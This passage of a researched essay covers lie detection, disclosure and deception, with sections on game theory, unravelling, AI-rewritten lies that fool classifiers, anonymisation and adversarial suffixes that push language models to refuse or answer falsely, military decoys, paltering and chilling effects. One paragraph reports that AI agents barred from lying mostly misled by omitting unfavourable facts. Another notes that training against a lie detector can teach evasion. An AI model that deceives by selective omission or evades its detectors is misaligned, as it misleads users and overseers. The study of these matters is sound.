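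Another problem, according to the encyclopedia, is that people may not carry out an intention even when others can see it. Two people may each see that the other means to cooperate, but if defecting is more advantageous when the moment comes, neither has a good reason to rely on what they saw. Gauthier's argument needs dispositions that last until people act. The philosopher Peter Danielson treated the players as computer programs that can read each other's code, and wrote one that cooperates with copies of itself and defects against programs that always defect. Unlike a person, a program can be fixed in advance so that it can't reconsider. But if one program tries to match its opponent's move and the other tries to do the opposite, neither can settle on a move.

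### Unravelling

People can also lose the ability to hide something even if no one detects a lie. Kartik credits Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, whose separate papers appeared in 1981, with beginning the study of situations in which people can withhold information but cannot lie about it. The simplest version leads to unravelling, where voluntary disclosure by some people makes the silence of others look like an admission.

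Suppose five drivers will cost their insurer $200, $400, $600, $800 and $1,000 a year in claims. The insurer can't tell them apart, so it charges each the average, $600. It then offers to charge drivers their true cost if they install a device that records how they drive. The $200 and $400 drivers accept. The remaining three cost $800 on average, so the insurer raises their price to $800, and the $600 driver accepts too. The last two cost $900 on average, so the insurer raises their price to $900, and the $800 driver accepts. Only the $1,000 driver is left, so the insurer now knows that driver's cost even without a device.

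Nobody forced the drivers to disclose anything, yet all but one would have paid at least as much if they had stayed silent. Two of the five end up paying more than they did originally, and a third pays the same.

The law professor Scott Peppet applied this reasoning to privacy in *Unraveling Privacy* (2011). Privacy law often tries to give people control over their own information. Peppet argued that this control can't protect people if those with good records share them to get a discount or a job, which puts pressure on everyone else to do the same. He expected the pressure to grow as it became cheap to share verified records of health, driving and finances.

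Unravelling can stop early for several reasons, some of which Peppet discussed:

- Disclosure has a cost. If the drivers value their privacy at $150 a year, the first three still accept the device. The $800 driver would then bear a total cost of $950, which is more than the $900 price of staying silent, so the last two keep their secret.
- Some people have nothing to disclose. Suppose five more drivers have the same costs but old cars that can't take the device. The insurer can't tell whether a silent driver is hiding something or drives an old car. The $800 driver now stays silent, because the average cost of those without the device is only $686.
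- People may not know the information themselves, or may not know that anyone wants it.
- The listener may not notice the silence, or may not understand what it implies.
- Social norms may discourage people from boasting about good results or asking others for theirs.

Tests with AI agents suggest that silence arouses suspicion. In *Verification Required* (2026), one agent tried to persuade another. When the rules prevented false claims, the persuader largely stopped inventing facts but tended to mention only the favourable ones, whereas the simplest version of unravelling would predict full disclosure. Across the wider set of matches, a model that relied heavily on omission made its listeners more sceptical and was less persuasive as a result.

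Unravelling would put less pressure on people to reveal their intentions than their driving records, because they usually can't prove that they have no secret plan. An employee who lets her employer read all her messages can show that she hasn't written to recruiters from that account, but not that she hasn't decided to resign. Still, if most employees share their messages, the employer may treat one who refuses as likely to leave.

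### Fearon and commitment between states

Even if everyone were honest about their intentions, they might still have reason not to trust one another. The philosopher David Hume described two farmers whose corn ripens a day apart. Both would gain by helping each other harvest, but the one who gets help first has no reason to return it the next day. The other expects this and refuses, so both lose their harvests. A lie detector would help only if the farmer who got help first planned to cheat. If he sincerely meant to return the help, he could still change his mind once his own corn was in.

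The political scientist James Fearon made a similar point about states in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). War is costly, so there should usually be a settlement that both sides prefer to fighting. Fearon argued that one reason rational leaders sometimes fail to reach one is that they have private information about their strength or resolve and an incentive to misrepresent it. AI-assisted inference could reduce that problem.

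Another of his answers is that a state may be unable to commit to keeping an agreement. Suppose states A and B are dividing a territory that yields 50 units of wealth this year and 50 next year. A would have a 70% chance of winning a war now but only a 30% chance next year, because B is growing stronger. The winner of a war gets all the territory's wealth from then on, and fighting costs each side 10 units.

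If A attacks now, it can expect 0.7 × 100 − 10 = 60. If it waits, B can offer it at most this year's entire wealth of 50. Next year A could expect only 0.3 × 50 − 10 = 5 from fighting, so B will have no reason to offer more than 5. Waiting gives A at most 55, so it attacks.

Both would prefer a deal in which A gets 50 this year and 15 next year. A would receive 65 and B 35, instead of the 60 and 20 they can expect from a war now. B may intend to honour this deal, and A may know it. But next year B will be able to cut A's share from 15 to 5, and A would accept that rather than fight. A attacks because it fears the terms it will have to accept later, not because it thinks B is lying. To prevent the war, B would need to bind itself in a way that still holds next year, for example by giving up some of the weapons that are making it stronger.

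## How people can hide from inference or mislead without lying

People who face a better lie detector may become more honest, but they may also try to make it fail or mislead others in ways it cannot recognise. Lying becomes impractical only if these responses take more effort than they are worth, and AI has made some of them much easier.

### Rewriting a lie so that it looks true

A liar can ask a chatbot to make a false statement sound more truthful. Kleinberg, Loconte and Verschuere (2025), in *Effective faking of verbal deception detection with target-aligned adversarial attacks*, tested this on 505 personal stories, 243 of them true. For the other 262, volunteers read a short summary of someone else's experience and wrote about it as if it were their own.

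GPT-4 Turbo rewrote the false stories to appear truthful, while the true ones stayed the same. The researchers then tested 981 people and two classifiers on the stories. Some people judged whether each story was true. Others rated only how detailed it was, because true accounts tend to contain more detail and this method had worked better in earlier studies. One classifier was a fine-tuned language model, and the other was a much simpler program that used the words and short phrases in each story.

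People who directly judged whether the original stories were true did no better than chance. After GPT-4 Turbo rewrote the false stories without further guidance, these judges rated them as more truthful than the true ones. People who rated the stories' detail could tell true from false originals slightly better than chance, but this ability was no longer statistically significant after the rewriting. The fine-tuned model's accuracy fell from 78% to 71%, while the simple program's stayed at 64%.

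In a second experiment, the researchers told a newer model, GPT-4o, which judge it had to fool. When the judges were people, they told it that readers would look for detail. When the judge was the simple program, they gave it the ten most informative words and phrases, such as "ago" and "recent", and the program's current estimate of the probability that the story was true. The table gives the results. People's ratings are measured by AUC, on which a perfect judge would score 1.

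| Judge | Stories rewritten to fool people | Stories rewritten to fool the program |
|---|---|---|
| People rating detail (AUC, chance = 0.50) | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| Simple program (accuracy) | 63% | 51% |

Rewriting a story to fool a particular judge reduced that judge's lie detection to chance, but had almost no effect on other judges. A liar who doesn't know how the detector works is therefore at a disadvantage. However, the human judges were not very accurate even before the rewriting, and nobody had warned them that some stories might be rewritten.

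A liar who can test a statement on a lie detector doesn't need to know how the detector works to fool it. In *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models*, Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues (2026) let attackers rewrite a story up to ten times and see the classifier's verdict and confidence after each attempt. The classifier was 78% accurate on stories of this kind, and the researchers used only stories it had classified correctly with at least 80% confidence. Llama 3.3, a freely available model, got 90.6% of the lies past the classifier, compared with 52.7% for human volunteers.

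Even when the researchers asked only for a paraphrase of the story, with no mention of deception, 35.4% of the lies got past the classifier at the first attempt. That rose to 53.8% when they asked for a version that looked true. Part of the effect may come from choosing stories on which the classifier was unusually confident, since almost any change would then tend to lower its confidence. Still, the result suggests that someone who has a chatbot tidy up or translate a false statement could fool a detector without trying to.

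When asked to make true stories look false, Llama 3.3 succeeded with only 4.2% of them, compared with 52.2% for the human volunteers, because it changed the text in much the same way whatever the researchers asked for. If honest people and liars all polish their statements with chatbots, a classifier like this one may label nearly every statement true.

Developers could respond by training detectors on rewritten lies. An employer could also treat signs of AI rewriting as suspicious, but many honest applicants use AI to improve their writing.

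Rewriting a statement changes only its words, so the methods that best resist it are likely to be those that rely on outside evidence. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that the verifiability approach, which looks for checkable details, still works when interviewers explain it to everyone beforehand. Honest people can name a witness or mention a card payment, but liars who do the same risk having someone call the witness or ask for the bank statement.

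Training an AI system against a lie detector can make it honest or teach it to evade the detector, according to FAR.AI's *Avoiding AI Deception*.

### Removing personal clues

Honest people may still want to hide where they live or what they earn. Older anonymisation software deletes names, addresses and other explicit identifiers, but leaves indirect clues that language models are good at using to infer such facts. Newer tools use a language model to find those clues and rewrite them.

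One such tool is IntentAnony, which Shen, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe in *You Only Anonymize What Is Not Intent-Relevant*. It works in four steps:

1. A language model works out what the writer is trying to do, such as asking for advice.
2. It lists the passages that together reveal each personal trait.
3. It sets a limit on how much the text may reveal about each trait, given the writer's purpose.
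4. It rewrites or removes the clues that the writer doesn't need.

For example, someone asking about child custody after a divorce has to mention the marriage, but not the tram they take to work.

Shen and colleagues compared the tool with four others by having an AI model guess eight traits from Reddit-style posts. They also scored how much of the original meaning survived, with a score of 1 if all of it did.

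| Version of the text | Traits guessed correctly | Meaning kept |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 65.0% | 1.00 |
| Azure, which masks explicit identifiers | 41.1% | 0.79 |
| DIPPER, which only paraphrases | 61.4% | 0.94 |
| RUPTA, which tries to balance privacy and usefulness | 41.7% | 0.83 |
| Adversarial Anonymizer, which rewrites in response to an AI's guesses | 36.5% | 0.83 |
| IntentAnony | 35.3% | 0.96 |

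Paraphrasing did almost nothing to hide people's traits, although it got many lies past Pfründer's classifier. A paraphrase that keeps the meaning also keeps most of the facts that reveal those traits.

IntentAnony protected some traits much better than others. Correct guesses fell from 59% to 10% for location and from 57% to 20% for occupation. For sex they fell only from 89% to 73%, and for income they didn't fall at all. Sex is hard to protect partly because a random guess is right about half the time. On a second set of posts, IntentAnony kept more of the meaning than Adversarial Anonymizer but allowed more correct guesses (41% versus 33%). Its users may therefore still have to choose between privacy and saying what they mean.

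In *Stop Tracking Me!*, Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026) argue that rewriting a post can never fully solve the problem, because an AI system can still guess from whatever is left. Besides rewriting, their defence adds a short string of text to the end of the post, designed to make a model refuse to guess. A program finds the string by replacing pieces of it at random and keeping the changes that make the model more likely to begin its answer with "I" and then a word of refusal, such as "cannot". Together, rewriting and the added string reduced correct guesses by openly available models from around 50% to below 5%.

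For models that answer anyway, Yan and colleagues search for a string that leads to a wrong answer, such as "male" for a woman. The string is meant to mislead whoever uses the model, which goes beyond hiding a fact.

The search needs access to the probabilities that a model assigns to each possible next word, so for closed models such as GPT-4o the researchers could offer only the rewriting. An investigator who notices a strange string at the end of a post can also delete it, leaving any clues that survived the rewriting. Posts often stay online for years, so a defence has to work against future models as well as current ones.

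People who hide their traits may still be identifiable. AI agents identified most of the Hacker News users in the deanonymisation tests even after a model had removed their names and other direct identifiers. Someone who wants to stay anonymous would have to remove identifying details from every post, including those they wrote before they knew about the risk, because an investigator may need only a few posts that they missed.

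### Decoys and the fog of war

Armies have similar reasons to hide from AI and can spend far more on it. Geist and Blumenthal (2019) argued in *Military Deception* that AI could help those who hide at least as much as those who search for them. Some analysts at the time expected better sensors to leave military forces nowhere to hide.

In one technique, two AI programs compete. One generates fakes, the other tries to detect them, and each improves in response. People have used this to make realistic photographs of imaginary faces, but it could also produce false radar or radio signals that resemble those of real military equipment. An army can make such fakes from detailed data on its own forces, while its opponent has to learn what the real equipment looks like from incomplete data, some of which may be false. The army can make this even harder by mixing artificial-looking signals into its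 genuine radio traffic, so that the opponent never gets an unaltered example.

Geist and Blumenthal used the term "fog of war machines" for automated systems that would plan such deceptions. These systems might try to convince an enemy of one falsehood, or produce so much confusing data that neither analysts nor their computers could make sense of it.

Geist developed the argument in a 2023 book, *Deterrence Under Uncertainty*. Lin (2025) reviews the book in *More Data Is Not the Answer* and gives two reasons why extra sensors may not remove uncertainty. One is that some of their data will be wrong, so analysts need a theory of which data to ignore. They can't get that theory from the data alone, because they don't know which data to trust.

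The other reason is that although each additional reading rules out some explanations of what is happening, it also makes it harder to calculate which explanation fits all the readings. In the worst case, the amount of calculation grows faster than computing power realistically could. But Lin notes that real battlefields may be easier than the worst case, and that an approximate answer may be good enough.

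Lin is more persuaded by the argument that the side being hunted will respond. A country whose missile launchers become easier to find will build decoys and jam sensors, and it can test these measures on its own equipment before an enemy sees them. Singer and Graham (2025) report in *To China's War Planners, AI is Just Another Thing to Deceive* that Chinese troops are already learning to change how their vehicles appear to cameras, radar and heat sensors, and to feed false data to an enemy's AI. In a January 2026 RAND report, Burdette and others advised the American military to look for ways to use AI in deception. These preparations show that military planners expect decoys to be useful, but they don't show that decoys will fool a capable enemy's sensors.

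The main reply is that decoys have to fool more and more sensors. An inflatable tank can fool a camera, but it also needs engine heat, a radar reflection and tracks in the mud to fool other sensors. *The Future of Deception in War* (Ryan and Singer, 2025) discusses Jones's Lemma, named after the British wartime scientist R. V. Jones. The lemma holds that deception becomes harder as the victim gains more sources of information, but more convincing as the deceiver controls more of those sources.

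*Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, 2022) likewise recommends combining data from different sources to make fooling military AI much more expensive. It also found that tricks designed to hide objects from AI are less of a threat in practice than academic research implies, partly because an enemy often has cheaper ways to hide them.

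Decoys and sensors matter less when the deception is about the purpose of real forces. In 2024 Ukraine moved many troops into its Sumy region, apparently to defend it against a Russian attack. They were actually the force that would invade Russia's neighbouring Kursk region. Ukraine also encouraged the belief that it was too weak for a large offensive. According to Ryan and Singer, Egypt did something similar in 1973, when it convinced Israel that its preparations for war were a routine exercise.

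The troops were really there, so Ukraine did not have to make false records of them agree with one another. More cameras would only have helped Russia count the troops more accurately, but Russia needed evidence of their purpose, such as engineers practising how to breach the border defences. The consistency argument is therefore much weaker against lies about intentions when the true plan and the cover story require the same preparations.

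### The cost of forging and the cost of checking

The consistency argument assumes that forging a set of records takes more work than checking it. Suppose 100 independent records bear on a false story, and the liar forges 90 of them to match it. Someone who checks 10 records at random has a 67% chance of finding at least one that the liar missed. With 20 records, the chance is 90%. The liar therefore has to forge nearly all the records to avoid being caught by someone who checks only a fifth of them.

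But the checker doesn't know who is lying, and has to check honest people's stories too. Let *b* be the share of stories that are false, *k* the number of records checked for each story, *C* the cost of each check, and *d* the chance that these checks expose a false story. The liar forges *m* records at a cost of *F* each. Then:

cost of checking, per liar exposed = *kC* / (*bd*)

cost of forging, per lie = *mF*

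If one story in 100 is false and checking a record costs 10 cents, checking 20 records per story costs about $221 for every liar exposed. Forging 90 records costs $450 at $5 each, but $90 at $1 each. AI reduces both the cost of forging a record (*F*) and the cost of checking one (*C*), so it could favour either side. It has made plausible emails almost free to forge, but it doesn't help someone alter a bank's own records without access to the bank's systems.

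Honest people's records sometimes contradict their true stories, perhaps because they lent someone a card or left their phone at home. If each record has a 1% chance of doing so, checking 20 records per person will wrongly flag about 18% of honest people. Investigating everyone flagged could cost far more than the original checks.

A liar may also go ahead even if forging costs more than checking, provided the lie is worth more than $450. Liars can often choose lies that few records could contradict. For example, someone who falsely claims to have spent last year in Brazil has a lot to forge, but someone who falsely says they plan to stay in their job may have nothing to forge, and their employer may have nothing to check.

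### Vagueness, silence and misleading truths

People who expect a lie to fail can avoid making a false statement. A company can be vague about its plans, which leaves a lie detector nothing to flag, as in Min and Ederer's model. But a vague answer may not reassure anyone, especially if rival companies give clear ones.

Refusing to answer also leaves a lie detector no answer to assess, though silence can look like an admission when others are willing to speak. A company can limit this by never commenting on rumours, true or false, so that its refusal reveals nothing about any particular one. But it has to refuse even when a truthful denial would calm its staff, because a single denial would make its next refusal look suspicious.

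A palter, or misleading truth, can be more effective than either. *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) reports two pilot studies and six experiments on palters, mostly about negotiation. In one example, a company has grown for ten years but expects no growth next year. Its negotiator mentions only the past growth to suggest that it will continue.

Many negotiators preferred paltering to lying outright. Those who paltered tended to get better terms than honest negotiators, but they were also more likely to end up with no deal, and their reputations suffered when the other side found out. People who paltered judged it by the truth of their words, while those they misled judged it by the false impression it created.

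Palters would be a serious problem for the kind of detector Harris hoped for. If it tests whether speakers believe each of their statements, the negotiator will pass. A detector that responds to guilt might miss the palter too, since people who palter can tell themselves they have been truthful. Better lie detection could therefore reduce lying without reducing the number of people who are misled.

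A direct question can sometimes expose a palter. If the other side asks whether the company expects to grow next year, the negotiator has to admit the truth, lie or visibly avoid the question. Answering with another palter is risky, because Rogers and colleagues found that people considered a palter especially unethical when it answered a direct question. AI could help without inferring what the negotiator is thinking, for example by pointing out during a meeting that the negotiator has talked about past sales but not answered the question about next year.

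### Steering attention

Proponents of the consistency argument expect that people will mislead others mainly by directing their attention, rather than by lying. They compare this to timed chess. Both players can see the whole board, but neither has time to consider every move, so a player can gain an advantage by drawing the other's attention to the wrong part of the board.

People can mislead with true information in several ways. A government can talk about a benefit expected in 20 years to distract people from costs they will face next month. A hospital with a rising death rate can publicise one patient's remarkable recovery, or start reporting waiting times instead because they have improved. These methods are old, but proponents expect AI to make such messages cheaper to produce and to tailor to each audience.

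Proponents predict that people who find lying harder will turn to steering attention instead, but they offer no measurements to show this. People can also combine the two, since a lie is less likely to be exposed if everyone is looking elsewhere.

AI should make some kinds of distraction less effective. A company that buries its layoff plan on page 3,000 of a public filing can no longer count on it going unread, because an employee can ask an AI system to search the whole document for it. But she has to think to search for layoffs. If she asks for a summary instead, the system's designers influence which facts she sees first.

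### Believing one's own story

Even a perfect lie detector can't catch someone who believes the false statement they are making, as Kozak probably did if he told the Ukrainians that Russia would not invade. An organisation that expects its spokespeople to face lie detectors could protect its plans by telling them nothing or a false version.

People may also mislead themselves. The psychologist William von Hippel and the evolutionary biologist Robert Trivers argued in *The Evolution and Psychology of Self-Deception* (2011) that self-deception evolved because it helps people deceive others. Liars may give themselves away through nervousness or the effort of keeping track of both the truth and the false story. Someone who believes the false story avoids both problems. Others may also punish that person less if the truth comes out, because an honest mistake seems less blameworthy than a lie.

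One objection is that people detect lies only slightly better than chance, which would have given our ancestors little reason to evolve a defence. Von Hippel and Trivers replied that experiments underestimate this ability, because participants usually judge strangers who have little at stake and can't be questioned. The psychologist Robert Kurzban questioned the idea of self-deception itself. If the mind consists of many systems that don't share all their information, one of them can be wrong without any deception.

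In *Deception and Self-Deception* (2019), the economists Peter Schwardmann and Joël van der Weele tested part of the theory in two experiments with 688 people in total. Participants completed a difficult task, and half then learned that they could earn money by convincing others that they had done well. When asked privately how well they had done, this half were more overconfident than the rest. The researchers also used imperfect feedback to raise some participants' confidence, which made them more persuasive face to face. The results support the idea that people come to believe what they can profit from saying. They don't show that self-deception evolved for this purpose, and overconfidence about a test is much milder than believing a false account of one's own plans.

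Self-deception can spread through an organisation. Ryan and Singer recall the British naval officers who championed battleships between the world wars and disregarded all evidence of what aircraft might do to them. They misled the government as well as themselves. A lie detector would presumably have shown that they were sincere, and ministers might have trusted them even more.

Better lie detectors could make this problem worse by giving people more reason to avoid learning inconvenient facts. A chief executive who will have to answer questions about layoffs has a reason not to ask for the forecast that would show they are necessary. She can then say sincerely that she plans no cuts. If she has said this every January and cut jobs every autumn, her staff can learn more from that record than from any test of her sincerity.

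## How people behave when they expect to be read

The chief executive avoids making a forecast because she expects someone to test her sincerity. The prospect of detection may also lead other people to tell fewer lies, keep quiet about things that are true but risky to say, and more often accuse one another of lying. These three reactions are easy to confuse.

Suppose a manager asks 100 employees about a troubled project. Without a lie detector, 20 lie, 30 report real problems and 50 say something true but harmless. With a detector, 10 lie, 10 report real problems, 50 say something true but harmless and 30 refuse to answer. The share of answers that are honest rises from 80% to 86%, but the manager receives a third as many reports of problems.

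### More accusations

*Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior* (von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues, 2024) used lies about intentions to test how an AI lie detector affects accusations. In the study, 986 people described something they planned to do the next weekend. Each person then wrote a false plan, based on another participant's activity that they did not intend to do themselves, and could earn £2 if a later reader believed it.

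After discarding poor answers, the researchers used the remaining 1,536 statements to train and test a classifier built on BERT, an older language model from Google. The classifier was right 67% of the time. It caught 81% of the lies but also flagged 47% of the true statements as lies.

Another 2,040 people each judged whether one statement was true. They knew that half the statements were lies, that a correct answer would earn them 50p, and that an accusation could cost the writer the bonus. The researchers randomly split them into four groups of 510. Judges without the detector were right 46% of the time, no better than chance.

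| Group | Judges who accused the writer | Correct accusations | Wrong accusations |
|---|---|---|---|
| No detector | 19% | 40 | 58 |
| Could ask for a verdict, but never received one | 23% | 55 | 63 |
| Always received a verdict | 30% | 94 | 61 |
| Could buy a verdict for 5p | 32% | 83 | 79 |

Only 31% of the judges in the last group bought the verdict, but those who did nearly always followed it. When the classifier labelled the statement a lie, 85% of the buyers accused the writer, compared with 40% of the judges who received the same verdict without asking.

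The group that never received a verdict lets us check whether buyers are simply people who like making accusations. In that group, 28% of those who asked for a verdict accused the writer, compared with 21% of those who didn't, a difference that could be due to chance.

Von Schenk and colleagues concluded that most judges who had not wanted a verdict ignored it. Their figures support this. If 30% of the judges who always received a verdict behaved like the buyers, and the other 70% accused one writer in five whatever the verdict, then 39% would accuse the writer after a "lie" verdict and 16% after a "truth" verdict. The actual figures were 40% and 13%.

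The researchers attribute the low accusation rate without a detector to the harm a false accusation does to both sides. It stigmatizes an honest person as a liar, and others may hold the accuser responsible. People are also bad at spotting lies, so keeping quiet is safer. Accusers who use an algorithm can shift some of the responsibility to it.

This is plausible, but the experiment did not test it directly. The judges were anonymous and faced no penalty for a false accusation beyond missing the 50p, so they risked much less than accusers usually do. Judges who said they would feel guiltier about a wrong accusation were neither more nor less likely to ask for the algorithm's verdict. Judges were more likely to ask if they thought the algorithm was better than people at detecting lies, which suggests that they also wanted to be right. A clearer test would vary who is held responsible for a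 mistake.

An earlier version of the experiment showed the same pattern. *What lies beneath* (Toulouse School of Economics, 2023) reports that about 30% of participants chose to use the detector, and more than 80% of those users made an accusation when it flagged a lie. Users made more false accusations but let far fewer lies pass.

Later experiments suggest that people resist accusations they didn't ask for. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025) showed 373 people stories about events such as car accidents, each with a verdict from a fictitious AI system. They told some participants that the system was 89% accurate and others that it was 54% accurate. Participants rated the stories themselves on a 100-point scale from deceptive to truthful. On average, they moved "lie" verdicts 19 points towards the truthful end, but "truth"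 verdicts only 5 points towards the deceptive end.

They disagreed more with "lie" verdicts when the system was more confident. This could partly be an effect of the scale, because an extreme verdict leaves more room to disagree. But the same effect should then have appeared with "truth" verdicts, and confidence made no significant difference to those when the researchers measured only the size of the disagreement.

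Participants lost accuracy by rejecting good advice. The more accurate system scored an AUC of 0.90, where chance is 0.5, while the people using it scored 0.76. Loconte and colleagues suggest that participants overrated their own ability, assumed that most people are honest, and were reluctant to call someone a liar.

*The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (Hazra, Bhattacharya et al., 2024) found that advice from a poor detector made people worse at identifying the truth than they had been on their own. This didn't happen when people were told how good the detector was, because they then relied on it less.

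Few people may want to use a lie detector. In *Lie Against AI* (Bershadskyy, Dinges and colleagues, 2025), sellers talked to buyers by video and sometimes had a financial reason to lie. Buyers were not good at detecting the lies, but few paid for a live AI detector or for other ways of learning the seller's private information. Overconfidence and distrust of algorithms may explain why.

### Fewer lies

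The accusation experiment can't show whether a detector makes people more honest, because the researchers required every writer to produce one true statement and one lie. To measure deterrence, researchers have to let people choose whether to lie.

In *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors*, Protte and Mir Djawadi (2025) had 170 students each privately draw a numbered card and report the number. One student per session won €15 times the number they reported. Nearly everyone drew a 2 because 95 of the 100 cards were 2s, which the students didn't know.

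Either a person or a computer might then check the winner's report. Higher reports were more likely to trigger a check, and bigger lies were more likely to bring a penalty. A winner who drew a 2 but reported a 6 had a 60% chance of a check and, if checked, a two-in-three chance of a penalty, which cut the prize to €15. The lie was worth €60 on average (0.6 × €90 + 0.4 × €15), compared with €30 for telling the truth.

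Some students knew these rules, while others knew only that a person or a machine would decide.

| Who checked | Rules | Honest | Lied, but not to the maximum | Reported a 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Known | 52% | 35% | 13% |
| Computer | Known | 51% | 39% | 10% |
| Person | Hidden | 60% | 19% | 21% |
| Computer | Hidden | 42% | 11% | 47% |

When students knew the rules, they lied about as often and by about as much whether a person or a computer checked them. When the rules were hidden, students who lied to the computer told bigger lies than those who lied to a person. The evidence on how many students lied is weaker, because the differences were not statistically significant.

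Every participant in the experiment was subject to checks, so it can't show how much honesty the checks produced. Protte and Mir Djawadi cite a meta-analysis that found cheating rates of about 50% in common lying experiments, which is close to the rate among their own students. But the tasks differ too much for this similarity to show that checking had no effect.

*Experimental economics for machine learning* repeated a well-known lying game with participants on camera. Behavior was much the same as in the original game, which had no cameras. Being filmed carries no penalty by itself, so people may have had little reason to change.

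In another game, a higher risk of exposure made lies smaller but not much rarer. *Who cares when Value (Mis)reporting may be found out* (Di Cagno, Güth and colleagues, 2024) had sellers tell buyers what a company was worth, with a known chance that the true value would leak before the buyer made an offer. Only 14.5% of the sellers' messages were truthful. Raising the chance of a leak from 10% to 40% had little effect on that share, but fewer sellers exaggerated the value and more understated it, perhaps to seem modest or to make a sale more likely.

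Buyers who learned the truth based their offers on the real value, but they did not explicitly punish the seller for lying. In the deterrence inequality, the chance of detection *q* was therefore up to 40% but the penalty *P* was close to zero, so a seller had little to lose by lying. Di Cagno and colleagues also reviewed experiments on bargaining and tax. In one, a 50% chance of detection reduced lying, while in another a 25% chance did not stop it. In tax experiments, people generally cheat less when audits are more likely or fines are larger. Detection can therefore reduce lying, but the evidence for this is strongest where detection leads to a penalty.

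Monitoring at work does not always improve behaviour. Protte and Mir Djawadi describe a study of a ride-hailing platform in which tighter algorithmic control was associated with more misconduct by drivers towards customers. In another study, Uber drivers were tracked more closely than conventional taxi drivers, yet they took profitable detours more often during surge pricing, when the app charges passengers more. Uber's prices may explain that result better than its tracking does. Neither study measured lying, or whether monitored drivers stopped reporting problems.

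### Fewer true but risky statements

People who have done nothing wrong may avoid a subject if they think someone is watching. Lawyers call this a chilling effect. The best-known evidence concerns what people read rather than what they say.

In June 2013 newspapers published documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, revealing large-scale surveillance of the internet. In *Chilling Effects* (2016), the legal scholar Jonathon Penney examined whether people afterwards avoided Wikipedia articles on sensitive topics. He chose the topics from a list of terms the Department of Homeland Security uses to monitor social media.

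The Signpost's *The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* (2017) describes a study of 48 Wikipedia articles related to terrorism, such as "dirty bomb" and "suicide attack". To check that readers found the topics sensitive, the researcher asked 415 people questions such as whether they would delete their browser history after reading about them. The articles had 81 million views between January 2012 and August 2014.

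Penney used an interrupted time series, which fits one straight line to the months before an event and another to the months after it. A standard way to write it is:

views in month *t* = *a* + *bt* + *cD* + *d*(*t* − *T*)*D*

Here *T* is June 2013, and *D* is 0 before that month and 1 from then on. The number *b* is the original trend, *c* is the sudden jump or drop, and *d* is the change in the trend. Comparing average views before and after June 2013 would not distinguish a sudden drop from a decline that had already begun.

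The analysis found an immediate drop in traffic of more than 30%. The drop was larger for the topics people had rated most sensitive. The Express Tribune's *Traffic to Wikipedia terrorism entries plunged after Snowden revelations, study finds* reported a much smaller decline for articles about American security forces, a presumably safer topic. These differences make a general fall in Wikipedia traffic an unlikely explanation.

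One weakness is that the data covered only desktop computers, as The Signpost pointed out, while readers were moving to phones. But they moved gradually, so the shift should change the slope of the lines more than cause a sudden drop.

Unusual months could distort the result more. *ADA Chilling Effects Extension*, a re-analysis of Penney's data, identified possible outliers in November 2012 and July 2014. Israel and Hamas fought in both months, so readers may have been following the news. Without a correction, a spike in November 2012 raises the end of the first line, and one in July 2014 tilts the second line so that it starts lower. Both effects make the drop in June 2013 look larger.

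Other studies found weaker effects. Penney reports that Marthews and Tucker found a drop of about 5% in Google searches for sensitive terms after the revelations. Sören Preibusch studied Bing searches and use of the privacy browser Tor, and found that changes in behaviour "faded quickly". In an experiment on the risk of embarrassing disclosures online, Hermstrüwer and Dickert found little sign of a chilling effect, although people who chose publicity may already have been more inclined to conform.

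The disagreement is partly about how long the effect lasts. Preibusch's data ended in January 2014, seven months before Penney's. Penney found both short-term and long-term declines, according to Citizen Lab's *Chilling Effects in the Digital Age* (2026), which describes an interview about his new book. The evidence for an immediate drop on Wikipedia is fairly good, but the size of the drop is less certain, and some readers may have found the same information elsewhere.

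In *Do Automated Legal Threats Reduce Freedom of Expression Online*, Matias, Mou and colleagues (2020) studied 9,818 Twitter accounts and found that people posted less after receiving automated legal notices, a common way of enforcing copyright. Posting less is closer to self-censorship than reading less is. But the drop doesn't show how many of the missing posts would have been true, lawful or worth reading. A legal threat is also more alarming than knowing that software might analyse a post.

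### From short games to years of detection

Short experiments are good at isolating causes. Von Schenk and colleagues assigned judges to groups at random, so they can conclude that the verdicts caused the rise in accusations from 19% to 30%. Penney could not randomly choose which readers learned about surveillance, so he had to rule out other explanations for the drop in traffic.

But the judges spent about four minutes on the experiment and assessed one stranger's weekend plans. They had no chance to learn from experience how often the detector was wrong, and the writers could not defend themselves or retaliate. Someone who used a detector on colleagues for years might accuse an honest friend, lose the friendship and stop using it. Or a few early successes might make that person trust it too much.

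Half of the statements in the experiment were lies. At that rate, 63% of the statements the classifier flagged as lies were lies. If people became more honest and only one statement in ten was a lie, that figure would fall to 16%, and anyone who still acted on the classifier's verdicts would mostly be accusing people who had told the truth.

Von Schenk and colleagues acknowledge that social effects may build up slowly and that online experiments are poorly suited to measuring them. More accusations could spread distrust or, if reasonably accurate, make people more honest. They expect that organisations may first use detectors on outsiders, such as suppliers, and later on their own staff. An employer could require managers to act on the verdicts, so the share of judges who chose to buy a verdict (31%) may be a poor guide to how much influence detectors would have.

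In a longer study, researchers could introduce a detector in randomly chosen offices of a company a year or two before the others. They could compare how often staff in the two groups accused one another, and how often they reported problems that later proved real. Counting lies about intentions would be harder, because the researchers would still not know what staff had actually intended.

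## Mutual openness, one-way surveillance and power

In a trial like this, the company would choose the detector, decide who had to be tested and keep the results. Its staff could not test the directors in return, which makes this one-way surveillance. The detector could catch an employee who lied about resigning while the directors went on lying about layoffs. Some writers instead propose reciprocal transparency, in which people under surveillance can also observe those who monitor them.

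### Brin's case for watching back

David Brin, a physicist and science-fiction writer, made the best-known case for mutual openness in *The Transparent Society* (1998). He argued that surveillance technology would spread regardless of the law, and that governments and rich people would always find ways to use it, so a ban would stop only ordinary people. Brin wanted citizens to have the same power to watch others, especially those who rule them.

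In a blog post about Estonia, Brin (2016) repeated the first step of the argument, that the elites of big nations would soon have all these tools. Estonia keeps citizens' records in a shared database, but it tells people who has looked at them, and officials have to answer questions about why. Brin acknowledged that this doesn't guarantee freedom, but he thought it gave activists a realistic chance of restraining the state.

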